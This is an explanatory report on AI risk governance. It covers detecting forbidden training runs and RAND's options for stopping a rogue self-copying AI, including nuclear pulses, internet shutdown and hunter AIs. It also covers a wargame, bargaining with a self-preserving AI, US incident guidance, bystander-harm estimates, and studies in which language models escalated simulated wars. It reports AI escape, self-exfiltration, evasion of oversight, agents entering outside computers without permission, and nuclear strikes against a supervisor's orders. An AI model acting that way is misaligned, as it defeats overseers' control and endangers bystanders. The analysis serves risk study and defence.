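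A forbidden training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test for several reasons. It produces nothing like the seismic waves that let other countries detect a nuclear explosion. An underground test has few innocent purposes, but a data centre may handle online shopping, scientific research and military work on the same day. And unlike a limit on explosive yield, a limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve.

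Missing a violation could also have worse consequences. In 1963, one undetected nuclear test was unlikely to decide a war because both superpowers already had large arsenals, but one undetected superintelligence might. A government that discovers the system after somebody has copied its weights is too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with penalties agreed beforehand.

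He also wants American and Chinese experts to test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, and their work became part of the verification system for a later test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test the methods. It also recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without anyone's cooperation.

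## Stopping an AI system that has already spread

If inspectors miss a forbidden project, or a company loses control of a system it had declared, the AI may copy itself to other computers before anyone reacts. A rogue AI is hardest to stop when its copies run on many machines in many countries and no owner can switch them off.

Deleting most of the copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose there are 10,000, and each makes one new copy a day. If defenders delete 99% of them in one day, the remaining 100 will be back to 10,000 within a week. In general, if each copy makes *g* new ones a day and defenders remove a share *r* of all copies each day, the number falls only if

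*(1 + g) × (1 − r) < 1*

When copies double daily, defenders must remove more than half of them every day. They can also make copying harder, which lowers the share they need to remove.

It is plausible that an AI could escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running, but there is too little evidence to estimate the probability. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, cites RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025. It reports that models show the potential to copy out their own weights, set up cloud servers and evade oversight. To escape, an AI would have to do all these things in sequence against real security, then keep its copies running. Models have improved a lot since those tests, and in 2026 several companies' agents accessed outside computers without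 permission. But OpenAI could still act against its own agents once it knew what they had done at Hugging Face.

A leading model needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed, so it can't avoid being shut down by moving to ordinary laptops. It might still be hard to shut down, because models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as the American news site Vox points out. Stopping a rogue AI might therefore mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

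*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines this and two other drastic measures, chosen because the United States might be able to take them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It considers only an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe, and gives no numerical chances of success.

### Nuclear pulses

The most extreme measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, which would produce high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage electronics and power lines. The pulse would act immediately over a wide area, and few other measures would let one country do so much so quickly.

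But the pulse from each explosion is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

The AI's computers might also survive an electromagnetic pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Power grids are probably more vulnerable, so a pulse could leave a data centre's chips intact while cutting power to nearby hospitals. A long blackout might still stop the AI, but it would also disable the people trying to fight it. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, it might recover first.

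Vermeer says that nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting them off. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like an American first strike and might retaliate. He concludes that the pulses may not be viable, and that defenders who know which data centres the AI is using would probably do better to cut the power to them.

### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and from coordinating the copies it already has. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

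One way to stop an AI system that has already spread is to make the large companies that carry most internet traffic withdraw their routes, the information other networks use to reach them. If they all did this at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the change. A capable AI might also find other routes through computers it controlled.

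The second is to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States and the rest are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. After that, people would have trouble reaching anything by name, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and might keep its access for longer.

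The third option is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks join. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But private connections and satellites would remain, and Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything in time to matter.

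Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. In the earlier model, suppose the number of copies would double each day but defenders remove 30% of them, so the number grows by 40% a day. If a shutdown cuts copying to one new copy a day for every four existing ones, the number falls by 12.5% a day instead. But defenders use the internet too. If losing it halves the share they can remove to 15%, the number grows by about 6% a day.

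Meanwhile, everyone else would be without many of the systems that run payments, traffic control, emergency services and power stations. How many people died would depend on which services failed and for how long. A country that had practised working offline could keep a shutdown going for longer.

### Sending AI after the rogue AI

The remaining option is specialised AI that spreads from computer to computer the way the rogue system does. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

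Both are speculative, so nobody can say how long they would take to build or to work. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to succeed than the other measures, and they would do less damage to infrastructure than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. A hunter might also be able to use whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

The main difficulty is keeping control of the hunter. To compete with a rogue AI, it may need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. An off-switch would help people remove digital vermin once the rogue AI is stopped, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because stopping the rogue AI could matter more than the clean-up.

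The owners of the infected computers might disagree. Vermin that used up a hospital's computing power could make its records unusable even if the rogue AI had been doing no harm. A hunter that deleted the wrong file could do the same. As with the guardian AI, a foreign government might also see an American program breaking into its computers as an attack.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, starting with specialised AI hunters, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear pulses only if everything else fails. But hunters can't easily reach infected computers once the internet is down, so defenders would have to place hunters in many countries beforehand, which would require those countries' consent.

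### When the remedy does more harm than the AI

A rogue AI doesn't have to be trying to destroy humanity. It might steal computing power and run scams to pay for more. A remedy is worth using only if

*chance that it works × harm it would prevent > harm it causes*

The table uses invented numbers and counts only deaths.

| Remedy | Deaths it causes | Chance that it works | Deaths the AI must threaten to justify it |
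|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to one group of data centres | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Shutting down the internet for a week | 10,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| Nuclear pulses | 1 million | 10% | 10 million |

An AI that would cause a few hundred deaths through fraud and disrupted services would justify cutting the power but not shutting down the internet. If it also had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be about a million and the shutdown would be justified, but at a chance of one in 10,000 the expected toll would be about 10,000 and it would not. The decision therefore depends on the AI's goals and capabilities, which officials may not know when they have to choose.

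### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might handle such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

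In the first turn, they learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

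Participants mainly discussed who was responsible for the attack, because each suspect called for a different response. If it was China, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, participants wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be hard for the United States to prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

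Waiting for proof would also give a rogue AI more time to spread. If its copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after the week between the two turns. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected. They also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive action.

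The exercise may exaggerate the importance of attribution, since its designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked participants how to deal with not knowing. The groups were also small, and in one run nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. But the conflict between fighting China and cooperating with it would exist in a real crisis too.

Many participants thought that by the second turn it might be almost impossible to respond effectively. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way to shut down particular machines instead of everything. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI, and the two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

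### Whether threats could stop a rogue AI

Participants also wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it, which might let them try to deter it. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work, because a highly capable rogue AI is unlikely to respond to threats as a human opponent would. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect.

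But the AI they describe is "self-preserving", so it has something to lose. Any system with aims can do better or worse at achieving them, which gives people something to threaten or offer. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI that escapes because it can't be sure that a successor would share its goals, and it wants to survive to pursue those goals itself. Such an AI would care about a believable threat to its survival, and the essay discusses using kill switches as leverage.

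People would struggle to make a threat that matters to the AI. Destroying one server does it little harm if thousands of other copies are still running. If people could destroy every copy, they would not need to make threats. They could threaten to shut down the internet, but the AI might doubt that they would do something so harmful to themselves.

An offer might work better than a threat. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of achieving something it values at 100 if it stays at large, so staying at large is worth 40 to it. People offer to let it run permanently on a few isolated computers if it reveals all its copies, and it values running there at 60. If it thinks they are 50% likely to keep their promise, the offer is worth 30 and it refuses. At 80%, the offer is worth 48 and it accepts.

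People would have a strong incentive to break that promise once they knew where the copies were, and the AI couldn't take them to court. A reputation for keeping such promises could also encourage other AI systems to escape and demand the same terms. Neither threats nor offers would influence a system with no lasting aims, such as one that keeps repeating a badly specified task. So it seems unwise to rely on deterring a rogue AI, although finding out whether it will negotiate could take very little effort.

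Generous and colleagues recommend preparing response teams and equipment in advance, and studying rogue behaviour on a computer with no outside connection. They also want more secrecy about how people detect and counter malicious AI, because developers train models on text that describes those methods. But too much secrecy would make it harder for hospitals and small companies to learn how to protect themselves.

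### Guidance for smaller incidents

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and beyond their operator's limits. The practices don't cover actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking. The table draws on National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

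| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and restrict ways to copy model weights |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation ready | Hold drills, and have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity | Place decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitoring | Keep agents away from the logs |
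| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Save the weights and records of blocked actions |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords it obtained |
| Recover | 7. Check containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected | Tell the owners of any system the agent broke into |
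| Report | 9. Notify the government | Report near-misses as well as incidents |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

These practices suit an incident at one company that can still find and stop its agents. CISA said they are aimed particularly at unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A developer can't shut down copies running on strangers' computers, so the sixth practice would do little against an AI that has already spread. The first would help most, by making it harder for the AI to copy its weights in the first place. Evidence the developer saves could also help others recognise the copies.

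Even a smaller incident can spread beyond the company where it starts. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that NIST's October guidance is written for developers, although their agents have repeatedly harmed outsiders.

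In a case between these incidents and a global catastrophe, an AI might spread to a few hundred rented servers in a dozen countries. Its developer couldn't stop it alone, and shutting down the internet would be far too destructive. Cloud companies could close the accounts it was using and local authorities could cut power to some sites, but they would all have to act before it moved. Vermeer wants governments to plan coordinated responses before a crisis. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that comprehensive emergency procedures could reduce the risk. Those procedures would have to settle who can order a foreign cloud company to disconnect its customers, because voluntary American guidance gives nobody that power.

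## How to assess the danger to bystanders

An official deciding whether to disconnect a cloud company to stop an AI can weigh the harm to the company's customers, but two AI systems fighting each other may have no reason to consider bystanders. In the bargaining model, neither side's calculation includes the losses of a bystander such as a hospital. Both sides can therefore reason perfectly and still start a fight that does far more harm than the prize is worth.

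In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, a small disagreement about who would win was enough to start a fight that cost each side only 1. Suppose the fight also costs bystanders 200. If a court could make the two sides pay that 200, the combined cost of fighting would rise from 2 to 202. That is more than the prize, so no disagreement about the odds could cause a fight.

The two sides also have little reason to avoid harming bystanders. An attacker might be able to spare them $50 million in damage by spending $1 million to confine an attack to its target, but it gains nothing from doing so unless it expects to be sued or punished for the damage.

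In principle, the bystanders could pay both sides not to fight. If a million people each stand to lose $500, and the fight is worth $10 million to the two sides combined, $20 from each person would be more than enough. But they would have to know about the fight beforehand and find a way to collect the money, and paying would give others a reason to start fights.

### How harm reaches bystanders

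The most common way a conflict between AI systems could harm bystanders is by damaging infrastructure they share with the two sides. An attacker may only want to cut the power to its rival's chips, but a hospital may depend on the same power line. Shared infrastructure is more dangerous because of correlated failures, which Hammond and colleagues list among the risks of connected AI systems. If 1,000 hospitals use separate software and each has a 1% chance of an outage, about ten will be offline and can send patients to their neighbours. If they all use the same software, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 go offline together. The average number of outages is the same, but in the second case no hospital can take another's patients during an outage.

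An attack can also spread past its target. A program that copies itself between machines may spread beyond the enemy's network, and its makers may not be able to stop it.

Attackers can deliberately endanger bystanders by threatening them to coerce a defender. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an AI might blackmail humanity by threatening a global catastrophe. On a smaller scale, an attacker that can't damage a hospital's defensive AI might threaten the patients instead. The patients are more useful as hostages the more the defender cares about them. A policy of never giving in removes the reason for such threats, but only if the attacker knows about the policy in advance.

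Retaliation can hit the wrong party. After the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017, which looked like the work of ordinary criminals, the British and American governments took until February 2018 to blame Russia publicly. A defensive AI that retaliates within seconds would have much less evidence, and might attack a school whose computer the attacker had hijacked.

Finally, a fight between AI systems could escalate to armed conflict between states, which would endanger anyone living near a target. Turchin and Denkenberger list the use of nuclear weapons against rival AI systems as a risk. They also point out that an AI might arm itself before it can predict consequences better than people can, so it could badly misjudge how a government would react.

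### A simple estimate

For each of these channels, a first estimate of the average yearly harm is

*conflicts per year × chance of spillover × people exposed × loss per person*

The table uses invented figures and assumes 50 conflicts a year.

| How the harm arrives | Chance per conflict | People exposed | Loss per person | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to shared infrastructure | 2% | 1 million | $500 | $500 million |
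| Attack spreads past its target | 1% | 200,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Threats against people the opponent cares about | 0.2% | 50,000 | $4,000 | $20 million |
| Retaliation against the wrong party | 0.5% | 100,000 | $2,000 | $50 million |
| Armed conflict between states | 1 in 50,000 | 1 billion | $10,000 | $10 billion |

In the first row, 50 conflicts, each with a 2% chance of spilling over, produce an average of one spillover a year. A million people then lose $500 each, for a total of $500 million. In the last row, 50 conflicts create a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, which adds $10 billion to the average yearly loss.

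The last row makes up 94% of the total and contains the number that is hardest to estimate, the likelihood of war. Halving the number of people in the first row would lower the total by about 2%. If war were ten times as likely, the total would rise from about $10.7 billion to $101 billion, and if it were a tenth as likely, the total would fall to under $2 billion.

We can't tell from experience which of these figures is right. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years is 97%. If it is one in 100, the chance is still 74%. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure, although the expected losses under the two figures differ by $90 billion a year.

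Even for cyberattacks that have already happened, one event can dominate the average. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, counts 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998. Only three offensive operations among them cost $800 million or more each, for a total of about $40 billion after inflation. That averages about $1.4 billion a year over 28 years, but half of it comes from one attack, Yaha, in 2002–3.

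An average in dollars also doesn't show who loses the money. A $500 loss may be a nuisance to an investor but leave someone else unable to buy several months of medicine. Deaths need to be counted separately from financial losses.

### What each method can establish

Researchers have several ways to fill in the numbers, and each leaves something important open.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
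|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | That a kind of harm can happen, and roughly what it cost | How often AI systems would cause it |
| Game-theoretic models | Which conditions make a fight or a threat worthwhile | How often those conditions occur |
| Simulated crises | What people or AI models choose in an invented crisis | Whether they would choose the same with real lives at stake |
| Tests of agents | How often a particular system harms outsiders in a fixed setting | How often that setting occurs in real use |
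| Incident records | What has already gone wrong | Cases that nobody noticed or reported |
| Expert judgement with fault trees | A reasoned probability for something that has never happened | Whether the tree is complete and the experts are right |

Comparing two methods is often more useful than refining one. Suppose an agent damages a stranger's computer in 5% of test runs, and companies give such agents 10,000 similar tasks a year. At that rate, the agents would cause 500 incidents a year. If a year's records contain only 20, either the test is much harsher than real use or most victims never report what happened. Hammond and colleagues want studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments, which would help show which explanation is right.

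A fault tree breaks a disaster down into the failures that would cause it. Suppose the disaster is that patients at a hospital die because of a fight between two AI systems. First, the hospital's records have to go offline, either because an attack hits the software supplier (a 5% chance in a year) or because a defensive AI shuts the supplier down (3%). The chance of at least one of these is 7.85% if they are independent. Then the backup has to fail (20%), and the staff have to be unable to work safely on paper (10%). Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 0.16% chance per year, or one in 640.

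The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. An attack that takes down the supplier may well corrupt the backup too. If the backup fails 90% of the time when the records go offline, the yearly chance rises to about one in 140. The analyst also has to think of every branch, which is difficult for a kind of conflict that nobody has seen.

When there is no data for a branch, analysts can ask experts. In structured expert judgement, the organisers first ask questions whose answers they know, to decide whose estimates deserve more weight. An expert's 90% ranges, for example, should contain the true answer about nine times in ten. But an expert who does well on questions about ordinary cyberattacks may still know little about wars between AI systems.

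How the organisers combine the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 100,000, the ordinary average is about one in 200, which implies an expected loss of $50 billion a year. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about one in 3,200, which implies $3.2 billion a year. Reporting both experts' figures and their reasons would be more honest than publishing either average alone.

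### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

Armed forces already estimate harm to civilians before they attack. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule of proportionality sets no numerical limit, and it allows more civilian harm when the target is more important.

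American military planners first look for civilian buildings in the area where a weapon could hurt people. If they find any, they consider a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another time of day. If civilians would still be in range, the planners estimate casualties from the type of building and the number of people usually in it at that hour. If the estimate is above a set limit, a more senior commander has to approve the strike. For example, if an office holds 80 people by day and 8 at night, and the weapon would kill or injure a quarter of them, striking at night cuts the expected casualties from 20 to 2.

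An army could require the same of its AI systems and have a person approve any attack above the limit. This would be harder for cyberattacks, because engineers can measure a bomb's damage radius on a test range, but a program that copies itself has no fixed radius. The published American method doesn't try to predict secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank catching fire, because planners can't do so consistently. Yet in a cyberattack, knock-on effects may cause most of the harm. Criminal gangs and rogue AI systems would also not make such estimates.

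### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya, which it spread through an accounting program that companies there used to report their taxes. The malware locked the files on each computer and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because it kept no record of the codes needed to unlock them. The attackers aimed to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices.

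*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how NotPetya reached companies around the world through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It spread partly using a tool that the NSA had developed and hackers had leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already released a patch, but NotPetya could steal passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. Many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of breaking their software, the same problem that took the hospital's records offline in the opening example.

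| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Couldn't fill some orders, including vaccines |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Customers of its European business still had delays six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Reinstalled 45,000 PCs; some port staff had to use paper |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Lost sales and had to restore its networks |
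| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $117 million | Production and shipping stopped at several sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Disruption to a dictation service for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Some sites had no email for days |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Less damage because it had not fully integrated its systems |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Many of the affected customers used savings and bank credit to keep up investment and employment. The researchers found no significant harm to the eight companies' suppliers or to the customers' customers.

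The $7.3 billion estimate is much less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the same study put customers' losses at $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020). Estimates for single companies vary too. Johansmeyer puts FedEx's loss at $1 billion, not $400 million.

Johansmeyer thinks people exaggerate the danger of spillover. The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, but he could trace only $4.9 billion of it, and he assumes that companies that published no figure lost little. He estimates that Russia's own companies lost perhaps $245 million, though he admits that part of the calculation is arbitrary. He cites insurance scholars who would call a single event severe if it cost 0.2% to 2% of a country's GDP. NotPetya cost Russia far less than this, and the world absorbed the total cost easily, so he wants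 governments to reconsider their reluctance to launch cyberattacks.

He is probably right that NotPetya did not threaten the world economy. But his $4.9 billion figure mostly covers direct victims' losses, and Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of the companies they studied lost about four times as much as the companies themselves. GDP is also a poor measure of harm to bystanders. In Russia, 0.2% of GDP was about $3 billion, so an attack that did $2 billion of damage to hospitals alone would fall below that threshold.

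NotPetya has two main limits as a guide to AI conflict. It was a fixed program, whereas an AI attacker might detect that it had left Ukraine and stop, or might find new ways to keep going when defenders blocked it. The study also measured only financial losses and left out hospitals and government agencies, which don't appear in its company data, so it can't show whether patients died.

### Stuxnet

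*A Fierce Domain* describes Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign. The control system at the Natanz enrichment plant was not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in, probably on a removable drive. Its makers designed it to spread from computer to computer to make this more likely.

Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* shows that an early version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, while replaying 21 seconds of normal readings on a loop in the control room. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed. It sped them up for 15 minutes towards a speed at which the rotors could fly apart, waited about 27 days, and then slowed them sharply for 50 minutes.

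Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but unproven because these centrifuges often broke anyway. Langner agrees that Stuxnet's actual effect is unclear.

Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. Of the infected computers that the security company Symantec found, 40% were outside Iran. But Siemens, which made the control equipment, said that none of its customers had suffered damage, because the destructive part ran only on systems that closely matched the centrifuge plant. NotPetya and Stuxnet both exposed many people, but the immediate loss per person from Stuxnet was close to zero.

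This restraint seems to have protected the attackers' secret as well as bystanders. Langner argues that they avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once because Iranian engineers would have found the cause. An AI system in an open fight would have less reason to hide its attacks. But tailoring Stuxnet took detailed knowledge of one plant, and AI might make such precision easy enough for ordinary attackers.

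An estimate of harm that covers only the original Stuxnet attack would leave out the danger to bystanders from later attacks it might prompt. Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American power grids, perhaps with a modified copy of Stuxnet. Langner also thought others would copy its methods, and counted about 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes. This danger is hard to quantify, but NotPetya's use of a leaked American tool shows that the worry was reasonable.

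### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, trading programs that reacted to each other helped turn a bad day on the American stock market into a crash, though nobody had attacked the market. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the two market regulators' official account, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives a detailed summary.

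Prices were already falling because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling $4.1 billion of E-minis, contracts whose value follows the share prices of 500 large American companies. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The investor had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

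High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began passing them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The investor's program sold faster when trading was heavier, which is dangerous because trading can get heavier without any more real buyers. Suppose normal trading is 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next minute. If traders passing contracts around raise the volume to 50,000, it sells 4,500.

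The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then the exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

The trouble in individual shares got worse. Many firms had built their own safety pauses into their programs, and so many programs withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Schapiro (2010), who then headed the SEC, said in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%. The most useful lesson for defensive AI is that a sensible pause for one firm can cause a crisis if every firm pauses separately, while a brief pause for a whole market can end one.

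At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down 998.5 points, which Borch equates to about $1 trillion. The market recovered most of this the same afternoon, and the main indices closed about 3% down. But some people had already sold at the bottom through "stop-loss" orders, which many small investors use to sell a share automatically if its price falls below a chosen level. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010) said that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. If they sold at 10% below the closing price, those investors lost over $200 million.

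The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back, because that sale fell short of the threshold. Regulators later introduced a trial scheme that paused trading in any participating share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found that high-frequency traders, who use fast programs, contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In a later summary for LSE's business blog, they explain that these traders would take on only a small amount of risk compared with the wave of selling. They also mention a similar sudden swing in American government bonds in October 2014, so the crash was not an isolated event.

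The crash shows that programs can harm outsiders unintentionally. An exchange can stop all trading at once and reverse the worst trades, but a similar remedy may not be possible in a conflict between AI systems. Nobody can stop the whole internet at once or reverse the deaths of hospital patients.

### What makes a risk serious

A risk to bystanders is more serious if it is more likely, if it could harm more people, if nobody can undo the harm, and if the people in danger can't protect themselves. A risk can deserve attention without meeting all of these conditions. A common fault that occasionally kills a patient matters even though it affects few people, and so does a pandemic that an AI helps to start, even though it may be very unlikely.

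Suppose one fault in hospital software kills ten people every year, and a conflict between AI systems has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill ten people a year on average. A government can measure the first risk, try a repair and see whether deaths fall. It may not learn that its estimate of the second was wrong until after the disaster, when hospitals have far more patients than they can treat. This is a reason to give the second risk more attention than its average suggests. But the one-in-10,000 estimate may be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so it would be unwise to neglect a proven repair because of that number alone.

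It is easier to find out whether bystanders can protect themselves than to estimate the probability of a disaster. Customers of the companies hit by NotPetya did better if they had another supplier, and a hospital can check in an afternoon whether it could find a patient's allergies with the computers off. A small clinic may have only one supplier and no way of knowing which AI systems that supplier is in conflict with, so someone else has to reduce its risk.

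## What simulated crises show about escalation and civilian harm

The danger to the hospital also depends on whether an AI system holds back once a conflict has begun, or escalates and attacks things that civilians rely on. Nobody has records of language models running a war, so researchers put models in charge of countries in a simulated crisis.

In a typical study, researchers tell a model that it leads a country, describe the crisis and the other countries, and give it a list of actions that runs from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All the countries choose at once. A program then works out the consequences and describes them to the players, who choose again. Afterwards, the researchers score each choice by how far it escalated the conflict or how many civilians it would probably have killed.

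*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that several later studies build on. In each run, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. Each run began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

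All five models escalated early in the game, and none de-escalated later. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. They also report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

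The scores depend on how the researchers weight each action. In this game, starting peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so a model would have to start peace talks 30 times to offset one strike. A different scale could change which model looks most dangerous, so it is safer to look at what the models did than at their total scores.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, so it could bluff. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

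| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

The accidents came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate technical faults and disobeyed orders. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The other side saw only the action and couldn't tell that it was unintended.

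Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, the model rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it seem far more cautious than it turned out to be.

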